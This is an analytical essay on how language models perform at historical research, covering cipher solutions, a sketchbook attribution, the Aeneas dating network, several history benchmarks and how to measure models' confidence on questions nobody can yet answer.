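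The model was not the first to make the identification, but the identification is now better supported because the curators reached the same name without seeing the model's answer. The two investigations are not fully independent, since both rely on Chabot's own diary. The curators took somewhere between one and two years, presumably alongside their other duties, to reach the name that the model reached in 22 minutes. After getting the model's answer, Humphries still had to wait for the archives.

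Other historians reacted calmly, according to 凤凰网. They asked about the method and joked about Chabot and chatbots. A Yale librarian welcomed the finding, though the university had not yet acted on it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the model for solving a major historical mystery, which overstates the importance of a sketchbook that few people had heard of.

Some critics objected that the problem was not typical of what historians do. Humphries replies that Zettek is a professional public historian who had spent years on this question. This is a fair but limited answer. Attributing documents is real historical work, and much other research depends on it. But a diary entry such as "I made a sketch" can confirm who produced a document, whereas no comparable evidence will ever confirm an explanation of why the fur trade declined.

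Humphries told Business Insider that he was much more ambivalent about the technology than people assume, that it has limits, and that he does not use it to write. In his first post, he also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra's answers can read like riddles and look wrong at first glance but turn out to be technically correct. He suspects that OpenAI trained it heavily on tasks such as mathematical proof, and finds its prose strangest when it has to answer from incomplete evidence. The evidence on an unresolved historical question is nearly always incomplete, so the model may be hardest to follow when readers most need to know how sure it is.

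The same post includes a more routine test that may matter more for everyday research. Humphries gave the model an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook and asked it to correct the errors against 353 images of the pages. Like the diary, the daybook supplied a way to catch mistakes, in this case through its arithmetic, which the model used. If a quantity times a price did not give the recorded subtotal, someone had probably misread a figure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had both done the job less thoroughly.

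### Ciphers broken in 2026

Ciphers suit language models well because a correct solution is easy to recognise. The simplest kind replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Because English is so repetitive, each letter of a message supplies roughly 3.2 of those bits. After about 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters, only one key is likely to produce readable text. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out this reasoning in the 1940s. More elaborate ciphers need longer messages, but the principle is the same, so someone who knows very little about a period can still be sure of having deciphered its secret letters correctly.

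The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church says the work required "very little" knowledge of codebreaking or the period. He then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution.

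Many unsolved problems in history are unsolved because nobody has had time to work on them. The letter had gone unread for over 200 years, though not necessarily because it was difficult. It was in an online academic archive, and The Straits Times suggests that breaking it without digital tools could have taken weeks, not years, but historians had more important things to do. Church thinks AI mostly adds "persistence", and the same could be said of its use on the sketchbook, which had hundreds of names to check.

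Tomokiyo says that people using AI have solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September 2026. He says he has mixed feelings about how easy it seemed, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." A few difficult ones remain, and he expects some to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to work from.

*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) lists two German military messages among the year's other solutions, both by GPT-6 Astra. One was a radio cipher from the First World War. The other was an army message of 10 July 1941, enciphered on an Enigma machine, which changes its substitution with every letter. An Enigma message is much easier to solve with a crib, a stretch of text whose original wording the codebreaker already knows or can easily guess.

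The model seems to have found such material by reading a website carefully. In July 2026, Frode Weierud, who researches the history of cryptology, had posted a note about collections of radio messages in the German Federal Archives, some enciphered and some in plain German. One collection came from the supply command of an SS division, and many of its messages were identical to ones on Weierud's own list. The model apparently noticed this note, and Breen considers that the decisive step, more than any codebreaking.

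The model then correctly cited two archive files that are not on Weierud's site. It also mentioned a private collection that he could not identify. When he wrote, Weierud was still going through the logs and could not tell whether the model had reached the archive's digitised holdings or found the files somewhere else.

This hardly matters for the message itself, since the key turns it into readable German however the model found the key. It would matter a great deal for a question like the causes of a war, where a historian has no key to try and can only judge the answer by the documents behind it. If a document's origin is unknown, nobody can tell whether it is genuine, or whether it is a copy of another document that the model has also counted.

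### A book that may not be in code

Breen also tried GPT-6 Astra on *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the English scholar and occultist John Dee produced with Edward Kelley in the sixteenth century. Kelley claimed to have received it from angels in their own language, and Dee believed him. The model concluded that the book consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables and is not in code.

The model supported its verdict by comparing how often characters repeat in the text with the record in Dee's diary. The repetitions increase after a certain date, and the model concluded that Kelley had become lazy. Breen finds the overall verdict sensible because Kelley was fairly clearly a charlatan.

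Failing to find a code is a much weaker result than breaking a cipher. A key that turned the book into readable sentences would overturn the verdict that it contains no code, but no discovery could confirm that verdict in the same way. The failure counts as evidence only to the extent that the model would have found a code if there were one. Suppose a reader initially thinks a code is as likely as not, and that the model would crack a real one 60% of the time (both numbers are illustrative). The model's failure then lowers the chance of a code to 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%, which is a useful shift but far from proof.

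The count of repetitions is more reliable, because anyone with the transcription can check it. Laziness could explain the repetitions, but so could a change in how Kelley dictated or how Dee wrote the syllables down. A sceptical reader who knew Kelley's reputation would have guessed "nonsense" before counting anything, so the model's reaching the same conclusion is poor evidence that it did so by reasoning.

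### Which problems are tractable

Breen offers five tests for whether a historical problem suits current models. The first four are whether experts have already identified it as needing a solution, whether the necessary data is online, whether it plays to the models' particular strengths, such as reading many languages or searching large collections, and whether writing custom software would help. The most important test, in his view, is whether someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer. He thinks this requirement largely explains why models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities.

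Breen thinks two kinds of work besides ciphers pass these tests. One is tracing texts through translations and adaptations. GPT-6 Astra was apparently the first to identify a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin, and a reader of both languages can check this by comparing the two passages. The other is connecting findings that specialists have reported in separate parts of the literature, as the model did with Weierud's note. Breen expects this second kind of work to have the largest effect.

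The second test looks too strict given the sketchbook case. Chabot's diary was on microfilm, but the model could solve the problem without reading it, with the help of an online footnote showing that the diary existed and a historian willing to write to an archive. Problems whose decisive document is on paper may therefore be solvable, as long as an online text mentions the document.

Of the six kinds of question, only checkable ones clearly pass the last test. The question of how many people lived in the Roman Empire fails for lack of records. Who was to blame for the war in 1914 and whether bombing Hiroshima was moral fail because no document could settle them. Who governs Crimea and what happened at Kyshtym are already known, so they aren't open problems.

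The recent successes are a poor guide to how models handle controversy, because they all come from questions on which balance and restraint matter least. They may still help indirectly, because large disputes contain small checkable questions. Historians of July 1914, for example, care about who had read which telegram by what hour, and a model that settled a dozen such points would improve the argument without ending it. Solving ciphers can't test whether a model would weigh those points sensibly.

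### Aeneas and the two dates of the *Res Gestae*

Aeneas is a specialised neural network that works on questions the evidence leaves open. It restores damaged Latin inscriptions and estimates where and when they were written. Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael present it in *conversing with antiquity* as a 2025 successor to Ithaca, their 2022 network for similar work. Unlike a chatbot, it learned from a narrow body of material, 176,861 Latin inscriptions, and it gives a date as a probability distribution, the form Lavan recommends for estimates of the Roman population.

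To date a text, Aeneas divides 800 BCE to 800 CE into 160 decades and gives each decade a probability. During training, its developers compared those probabilities with the dates historians had assigned. If historians dated a tombstone to between 1 and 50 CE, the target was 20% for each of those five decades and 0% for the rest. The penalty was the sum, over all the decades, of *p* × log(*p* / *q*), where *p* is the target and *q* is the network's probability. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge.

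This penalty favors two peaks when the clues in a text point to two periods. For example, a set phrase might appear in 300 inscriptions, 100 from the last decade BCE and 200 from the second decade CE. If a new text has this phrase and no other clue, the network does best by giving a third of the probability to the earlier decade and two thirds to the later one.

Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus wrote the *Res Gestae*, his account of his own achievements. He states in the text that he is writing in his seventy-sixth year, which means 13 or 14 CE, but some scholars think he had composed most of it by about 2 BCE and updated it later. The model Aeneas estimated dates for the text that matched both positions, with a larger peak at 10 to 20 CE and a smaller one at 10 to 1 BCE.

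The network may have produced two peaks because the text mixes features from two periods. The *Res Gestae* ends with the title "Father of his Country", which Augustus received in 2 BCE, and elsewhere mentions the census of 14 CE. A network that has learned to associate titles, names and monuments with particular decades could produce a peak for each period without weighing the evidence as the experts did.

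A historian would combine these clues differently, because no passage can be older than the latest event it mentions. The epitaph of a soldier who died in 14 CE might list decorations from 2 BCE, but a historian would still date it to 14 CE or later. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by collecting inscriptions that have a secure late date but describe much earlier events, and checking whether Aeneas gives one peak or two. Two peaks for these inscriptions would suggest that the peaks for the *Res Gestae* also come from mixed features.

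Even a well-judged probability distribution would fit this case awkwardly. Putting a third of the probability on one date and two thirds on another implies that the text was written at one time or the other, but the scholars who favour an early date mostly believe in a first version around 2 BCE and a revision near the end of Augustus's life. The surviving copies were carved after he died. Aeneas was trained mainly on the dates of inscriptions, so its later peak may partly reflect when such texts were carved, whereas the scholars are arguing about when Augustus composed the text.

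The match with scholarship is still encouraging, because a system that named 14 CE with near certainty would have hidden a real dispute. But this is only one text, chosen because it is famous. Judging how far to trust Aeneas's probabilities requires testing them on many inscriptions with known dates.

### The attempts that nobody writes up

The sketchbook case shows that a model can form a hypothesis about an open historical problem and name the document that would test it. One documented success is enough to show this is possible, even if other attempts fail, but it provides very little evidence of how often such attempts work.

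Historians' posts about a model solving an old puzzle don't show how often models succeed, because historians whose model failed may not post about it. Five such posts could come from about ten attempts if models succeed half the time, or from about a hundred if they succeed one time in twenty. This objection applies less to Humphries than to most, since he chose a problem he expected the model to fail and also tried it on a second model, but his post still spread because of how the test came out.

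Failures are also hard to spot. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, was published. ChatGPT named the wrong author. After being corrected, it pointed to a real mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary. In a later session it said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and in a third it recommended a neo-Nazi edition as a scholarly resource. It gave all these answers with the same confidence. Waddington, who has used AI in research for two and a half years and often found it remarkable, noticed the errors only because she already knew the material.

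A better record would start from a list of problems fixed in advance and report every attempt. Tomokiyo's list of ciphers is the closest so far, because most of it cannot have been chosen to make the models look good, and most of the ciphers on it have now been solved. It still omits how many tries each solution took and how many false solutions people discarded. Mistakes are also unusually easy to detect in ciphers, because a wrong key produces gibberish, while a wrong name for the artist of a sketchbook looks just like a right one. If Fable 5.2 had picked McGillivray from the same entry in Frobisher's diary, Humphries would have had a plausible answer and no quick way to see that it was false.

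## History tests with an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to every model, so it records failures as well as successes. Marking the answers is hard because each question needs a correct answer, and in history the experts often disagree about what that is. Researchers have worked around this by asking only about small details, by giving marks for each point an answer makes, or by waiting for someone to confirm a solution.

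### Building a key from a databank

HiST-LLM, which Hauser and colleagues published in 2024, consists of questions about whether one characteristic, such as writing or a court system, existed in one society during one period. The questions come from the Seshat databank and cover 383 characteristics and more than 600 societies, with about 36,000 data points in total. Historians can agree that the Fatimid Caliphate had a library open to all classes, even as they go on arguing about why it declined.

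A board of scholars chose the characteristics. Research assistants then read the scholarship, most of it in English, and entered a value for each society with a reference and a paragraph justifying it. Outside experts reviewed about 14,000 of the entries. Graduate-level assistants produced the other 22,000 under supervision, and the team expects a full review to change fewer than 5% of them.

There are four possible answers. "Present" and "Absent" mean that the evidence points to the characteristic being present or absent. "Inferred Present" and "Inferred Absent" mean that direct evidence is thin or missing, but indirect evidence points that way. For the Fatimid library, the key gives "Present", because sources describe the building. For professional army officers in the early French kingdom, it gives "Inferred Present", because the constable was one of the four great officers of the crown,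 which suggests that there was a body of professional officers but doesn't prove it. So a model has to know both what historians concluded and what kind of evidence they relied on.

### Why guessing scores 25%

A program that always answered "Present" would get 47% of the questions right without knowing any history, so Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy. They grouped the questions by correct answer, calculated the share a model got right in each of the four groups, and averaged the four shares. The program that always answers "Present" gets 100% in one group and 0% in the other three, an average of 25%.

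Any other way of guessing gives the same result. If a guesser picks the four answers with probabilities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, those are also its expected scores on the four groups. They add up to 1, so their average is a quarter.

The choice of measure matters a lot. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page gives plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, for the same seven models.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
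|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.7% | 39.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| Always answering "Present" | 47% | 25% |

Llama-3.1-70B narrowly had the highest plain accuracy, while two of the models scored below the baseline program, which uses no historical knowledge. Every model beat guessing on balanced accuracy, and GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on that measure.

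Distinguishing evidence from inference was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers scored the models on "Present" and "Absent" alone, where guessing gives 50%, the best model reached 63.2%. Scores were higher for very early societies. GPT-4-Turbo managed 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE but 38.7% for the years after 1500 CE. One likely reason is that an early date alone rules out many things, such as written fiction in 7500 BCE, so a model can answer correctly without knowing anything about the particular society.

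The instructions printed in the paper label the answer choices inconsistently. The general instructions assign the letter B to "Absent" and D to "Inferred Absent", while the questions and worked examples assign B to "Inferred Present" and D to "Absent". If the models saw both versions, some of their mistakes may have come from the conflicting labels rather than from gaps in their knowledge of history.

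The 46% figure comes from 2024 models, which are now several generations old, so it doesn't measure what models know today. In a statement from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, Hauser looked forward to testing newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but in July 2026 the Stanford AIMS Lab still listed only the original seven. History has also received little attention in work on reasoning models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 disciplines and found no reasoning model built specially for history or archaeology.

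### Marking an answer point by point

Chinese dynasties chose officials through the imperial examinations for over 1,300 years. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 400 questions about that system, written by historians, which the models answer in their own words. Some questions test the meaning of a term, some test facts, such as how Qing officials stopped candidates from smuggling in notes, and some test historical reasoning, such as comparing institutions or weighing scholars' views. In a fourth task, the model writes an essay as if it were a candidate. The essay loses 60 points if it uses a character from a forbidden imperial name, because the same mistake could have disqualified a real candidate.

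Each question has its own checklist, with 27 items on average. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus penalties for faults such as inventing a source, divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero. A model judge, DeepSeek-R1, decides whether the answer meets each item. The researchers chose it from six candidates because its marks on 50 sample answers came closest to the historians' marks, with a correlation of 0.77. That correlation is respectable, but the judge may still mark a fair number of individual items wrongly.

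Unlike a single correct answer, a checklist can test whether a model knows a position in a scholarly dispute without requiring the model to agree with it. One question asks what scholars have proposed about the link between the examinations and the changes in Chinese society between the Tang and Song dynasties. An answer earns five points for reporting the theory of Naito Konan, a Japanese historian of the early twentieth century, that the examinations changed fundamentally between the two dynasties.

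The models did worst at bringing scholars' views together. Most met between 2% and 12% of the checklist items on this skill, and the best met about 23%. These percentages are rough because only 97 of the 10,891 items test it. The historians also threw out questions so contested that they could not agree on stable criteria for marking them. The test therefore covers disputes whose main positions are already well known, and leaves out the ones where a model would most need judgement.

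About 20 history professors and doctoral students took the first three tasks, some from memory and some with books. The table compares them with three of the 18 models.

| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with books | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 33.97 |
| Historians without books | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.33 |
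| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 15.30 |

The best models, working from memory, slightly outscored historians who did the same but fell far behind historians who could look things up. Books raised the historians' average by 31 points, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 26 points below the historians who had them, so much of the gap could come from access to specialist literature. In a separate experiment by Gao and colleagues, passages from Chinese Wikipedia did not help Gemini or Qwen, but a general encyclopedia is a poor substitute for specialist work on subjects such as Qing examination rules.

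The scores also depend heavily on the instructions. On the full set of questions in these three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 13 to 26 when the prompt included instructions to cover what, why, when, who, where and how, and to list rival views on any controversy. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, went from 23 to 36. With 27 items to meet, a short answer loses marks for everything it leaves out, including facts the model could have supplied. A low score here is therefore partly the result of a prompt that didn't specify how much detail the examiners wanted.

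### Questions that nobody had answered

Another approach starts without an answer key. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 questions that went unsolved on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, on topics from mathematics to science fiction and history. Models cannot have memorized the answers if nobody has written them down, and a correct answer is useful in itself.

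Marking has two stages. Finding an error in a proposed solution is often easier than producing a solution, so automatic validators, which combine several checks by language models, first discard answers that look wrong. Experts in the subject then examine the remaining answers, and a question counts as solved only when they confirm an answer.

The leaderboard on Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* showed ten solved questions in June 2026. People had confirmed four of the 75 answers from OpenAI's o3 Pro that passed the validators, and none of the 88 from GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's answers may have been right, because the unconfirmed answers include any that nobody has examined. Still, a pass from the validators is weak evidence on its own. All nine models on the leaderboard date from 2025 or earlier, so the total is a poor guide to what current systems could solve.

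Few of the questions in the set are about history. Science accounts for 395 of the 500, and the two categories that cover culture, recreation and the arts have 51 in total. Nobody had confirmed a solution to any of those 51.

That pattern follows from how the questions are chosen and checked. Nie and colleagues kept only questions that their filters and reviewers found well defined, which would exclude "Who was to blame for the war in 1914?" Of the remaining questions, people can mark as solved only those whose answers a stranger can confirm. A mathematician can read a proof in an afternoon, but confirming a historical answer may mean ordering documents from an archive, as it did with Chabot's diary. A set like this measures progress on checkable questions, so a model's score could rise a lot without the model getting better at handling disagreement.

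### Do scores collapse on harder tests?

Language models appear much better at history on some benchmarks than on others. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that scores collapsed when test makers removed questions that had leaked into training data, moved from Western to global history, or replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognizing patterns but that historical reasoning "remains beyond the current capabilities" of the most advanced models.

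Hauser and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history but 46.0% on HiST-LLM. HiST-LLM covers more of the world, asks about more obscure matters, and requires the model to separate evidence from inference. It also uses a stricter measure than plain accuracy, which would put the score at 53.0%. Geography seems to explain little of the remaining gap, because GPT-4-Turbo scored only 44.4% on HiST-LLM's European questions, lower than its 49.2% for Latin America, though it did worse on Oceania, at 38.0%. Comparing whole benchmarks cannot separate the effects of these differences. That would require a test that changes one at a time.

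Hutchinson submitted the article in November 2025, so it does not cover models released in 2026. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these on the history paper of the *Matura*, Poland's school-leaving exam. Most of the questions are open-ended, many require interpreting a document or picture, and about half concern Polish history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

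So open-ended questions alone do not cause very low scores. The two leading models also did well on national history, although the other six scored 2 to 11 points lower on Polish questions than on global ones. The imperial examination test is also open-ended, yet Gemini 3 Pro, a close predecessor of the model that got 96.2% on the Polish test, averaged only about 34. How obscure the questions are and how strictly the answers are marked seem to matter much more than the format.

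The possibility that the models were trained on the exam questions and answers is harder to dismiss. Trzoss and colleagues accept that this may have happened, since the *Matura* papers and their official answers are online. They note that scores varied little by year, although the 2023 paper had been online longest. This is only mildly reassuring because the newest models could have trained on all three years' papers.

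A more serious objection to the 96% is that the examiners' mark scheme hardly rewards reasoning in the essays. Some topics required the candidate to argue against a thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Yet across the models, essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. Pupils choose one of three essay topics, but the models wrote on all three, so essays made up half of the marks available to them (45 of 90).

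The short answers contain better evidence. Six of the eight models failed a question about the order in which certain documents were written, because they compared what the documents described instead of who wrote them and when. This is a basic mistake in handling sources, since a chronicle about the tenth century may have been written later than a letter about the twelfth. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided it. On another question, about which of three documents came first, both Gemini models and Grok 4 got full marks in every attempt, while GPT-5.4 scored in only one of three. It is hard to call the skill "beyond" the models when some have it and others show it unreliably.

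Hutchinson's conclusion was reasonable for models that consistently failed such questions. It no longer holds in general, since GPT-6.2 Astra's work on the 1808 sketchbook is hard to describe as anything but historical reasoning. A narrower claim, that models are poor at bringing rival interpretations together, may still be right. This was their weakest skill in the test by Gao and colleagues, though those models also date from 2025. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* could help test the claim with its 414 questions on interpreting sources in several languages and media. Running the imperial examination test on a current model with access to a library would be a more direct check, because its checklist already includes items on rival views.

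### What an answer key hides

*Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* (2026), an editorial introducing a journal's special collection, argues that benchmarking in these fields increasingly starts before any model is tested, when scholars construct the things they will measure. Two worked examples from HiST-LLM show why this matters. The first asks whether Persian kings of the Achaemenid Empire automatically became gods after death. The key gives "Absent" because there is "no evidence" of it. Someone applying the definitions strictly might prefer "Inferred Absent", because a lack of evidence for a practice is not direct evidence against it. The second concerns local administrators under the Late Shang, a Chinese dynasty of the second millennium BCE. The key gives "Present", and the justification describes local rulers and elite families, loosely tied to the king,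 who played a "quasi-administrative role".

Both decisions are defensible, and so are the alternatives. But once the entry is in the key, a model that chose an alternative is marked wrong. GPT-4o used the two "inferred" answers much more often than the other models did. The reason may have been ignorance or a stricter idea of what counts as direct evidence, and the score cannot show which.

The full databank also records when a matter is contested, but HiST-LLM has no answer option for disagreement, and its instructions require the model to choose a letter even if it is unsure. Another worked example, about whether religious thought in ancient Cappadocia distinguished men from women, begins "There is disagreement about the degree of sexual equality in Zoroastrianism" and ends with "Present". That answer may well be correct, since scholars can disagree about the degree and still accept that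 a distinction existed. But a model that answered only "Scholars disagree" would get no marks, even where that was true and the key recorded only one side's view.

A perfect score is therefore the wrong standard. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but no experts took the test. As an illustration, if one entry in five were contested, specialists split 60 to 40 on each of these, and one specialist wrote the key, a second specialist would agree with the first on a contested entry with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The second specialist would then match the key on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.52, or about 90%, of all entries. The 2024 scores are far too low for such disagreement to explain. But if a model scored 88%, its remaining errors might be no more than ordinary disagreement among specialists. In that case, a developer who trained the model to remove them would be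 teaching it one specialist's opinions.

Adding "Disputed" as a fifth answer, based on the databank's own notes on what is contested, would partly remedy this. Under balanced accuracy, a model would not gain by overusing it, since always answering "Disputed" would score 20%. Fane and Surdeanu's test on Wikidata already checks whether models acknowledge disputes. Someone would still have to decide which entries deserve the label, and specialists would disagree about some of those too.

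## Measuring confidence when nobody knows the answer

The label "Disputed" would show that historians disagree, but readers usually also want to know how far the evidence favours one side, which a chatbot can express as a probability. Such probabilities are easy to check in weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them. The same check can't be done for open historical questions, because nobody knows which answers are correct.

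### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model that stated 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and got 75 right would have an error of 0.15.

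A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, on which half of all answers were right. A program that gave every answer 50% confidence had a calibration error of zero, though its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises that program. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while answering 100% for every true claim and 0% for every false one scores 0.

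The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a chance *q* of being true and a model gives it probability *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the model's reply. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a model does best by stating its actual probability.

Neither the Brier score nor the calibration error can be calculated without knowing which claims are true. Suppose a model gives 70% to the claim that a monastery was founded on date A. Its Brier score is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, and nobody knows which. Adding more unresolved claims would not help, because their outcomes are unknown too. The calibration error depends on the share of claims that turned out to be right, which is also unknown.

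### Questions that only the examiner can answer

Researchers can still score a model's confidence against a known answer by asking about facts that they have checked and the model has no way to look up. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them labelled "unknowable". One was about the colour of the kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The model picks one of four options and states how likely its choice is to be right. Picking at random and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, because the guesser scores 0.75² a quarter of the time and 0.25² otherwise.

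Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores over all 200 questions, at 0.103. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored about the same, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the right option 55% of the time but scored 0.367, so its main problem was overconfidence.

The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right far more often than that. General knowledge presumably helped, since a street kiosk is more likely to be green than pink. ffrench-Constant and colleagues think underconfidence is better than overconfidence in most uses. That seems right, but underconfidence still hides information from the user. For example, "We cannot know" is a poor answer to a question about the size of the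 Roman population, because the evidence rules out both 5 million and 500 million.

The kiosk is only partly like an open historical question, because it had one colour, people saw it, and no sources conflict about it. A good score shows that a model can detect when it lacks information, which is a different skill from judging between conflicting sources, such as a charter and a chronicle. When nobody knows the answer, researchers have four main substitutes for the outcome, each with a serious weakness.

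### Disputes that were later settled

For three decades Americans argued about the identity of "Deep Throat", the secret source who helped the *Washington Post* report the Watergate scandal. In 2005 Mark Felt, a former deputy head of the FBI, said he was the source, and the newspaper confirmed it. A model whose training text stopped in 2004 could have given each suspect a probability, and researchers could have checked those probabilities against Felt's announcement.

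A researcher would collect many disputes that have since been settled and choose a model whose training ended before then. With web search turned off, the model would give a probability for each rival answer, and the researcher would compute the calibration error and the Brier score. Models trained only on old text could be tested on disputes settled generations ago, while a current commercial model could be tested only on those settled since its training ended.

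Testing models on disputes that were later settled comes closest to measuring whether their confidence matches their accuracy, but it requires many disputes. If a model's 70% claims are right 70% of the time, the share that is right in a sample of *n* independent claims will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.21/*n*). Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 80% with reasonable certainty takes about 84 claims made at 70% confidence, and few historical disputes end as clearly as the one over Deep Throat's identity.

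Whoever lists the suspects also knows how each dispute ended. A question writer today will certainly include Mark Felt among the suspects for Deep Throat and may leave out someone who looked likelier in 2004. Taking the list from books published before the answer came out would fix that.

There is no similar fix for the difference between disputes that get settled and disputes that don't. Mark Felt was alive to confirm that he was Deep Throat, but nobody alive knows how many people lived in the Roman Empire. A model might be well calibrated on questions that a confession or a DNA test can settle and wildly overconfident on the rest, and a test built only from the first kind could not reveal the overconfidence.

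### Comparing a model with the experts

When a question will never be resolved, a researcher can survey specialists and compare the model's probabilities with their views. Suppose 70% of the experts favour date A for a monastery's founding and 30% favour date B, while three models give A probabilities of 95%, 70% and 50%. Calculating each model's expected Brier score requires the true chance that A is correct. Because a past date is either right or wrong, "true chance" has to mean how often claims with this much evidence prove correct across many similar disputes.

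| Model's probability for A | Expected score if the true chance is 70% | If it is 95% | If it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true chance is 70%, the model that matches the experts does best, and the confident model does worse than the one that answers 50%. If the true chance is 95%, high confidence is justified. If it is 40%, matching the experts is worse than answering 50%. A survey of experts cannot establish which of these chances is the true one.

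The share of experts who favor an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is true, partly because a vote doesn't record how sure the voter is. If ten historians read the same charter and each concludes that answer A is 55% likely, a poll would show ten votes for A and none for B. A model that gave A a probability of 100% would match the poll but overstate the confidence of all ten historians.

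If ten historians all rely on one chronicle, their votes are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The result may also depend on who is asked, since specialists in monastic charters and people who write general histories may split quite differently. Small surveys are noisy too. If seven out of ten historians favour A, that is statistically compatible with anywhere from 35% to 93% of the profession favouring it.

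Asking the experts for probabilities instead of votes removes the first of these problems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares experts' median probabilities for six political events with those of an online forecasting community and of systems from three AI forecasting companies. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can check how well calibrated the experts themselves were. Historians of the Middle Ages have no comparable record, so a researcher can't tell how far to trust a 70% probability from them.

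Matching the spread of human answers can also be an aim in its own right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this distributional pluralism, meaning that a model should give each answer about as often as people in some stated group do. The human distribution is estimated from a sample, so the target is uncertain too. This aim makes some sense for a moral question, such as whether the bombing of Hiroshima was justified, because no hidden fact could prove the group wrong, whereas the group's split over a date is only a proxy for the evidence.

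A tester can separate the two by asking what share of specialists favour date A and how likely A is to be right. In the earlier example of five books and one chronicle, a model could correctly report that most historians favour A and still give A a 33% chance of being right. A survey of specialists can check the first answer. A model that always gives the same number for both is probably not weighing the evidence.

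### When the annotators disagree

Expert disagreement is a problem even when researchers have an answer key, because someone has to decide which experts the key follows. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used conversations in which pupils explained their reasoning on maths problems to a chatbot. Three trained annotators judged whether each pupil had met a written criterion. They were unanimous on 1,887 judgements and split two to one on 213. Three small models made the same judgements and stated their confidence, and Burleigh counted the annotators' majority view as correct.

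| Model | Calibration error, unanimous | Calibration error, split | Average confidence, unanimous | Average confidence, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.07 | 0.37 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.18 | 82% | 77% |

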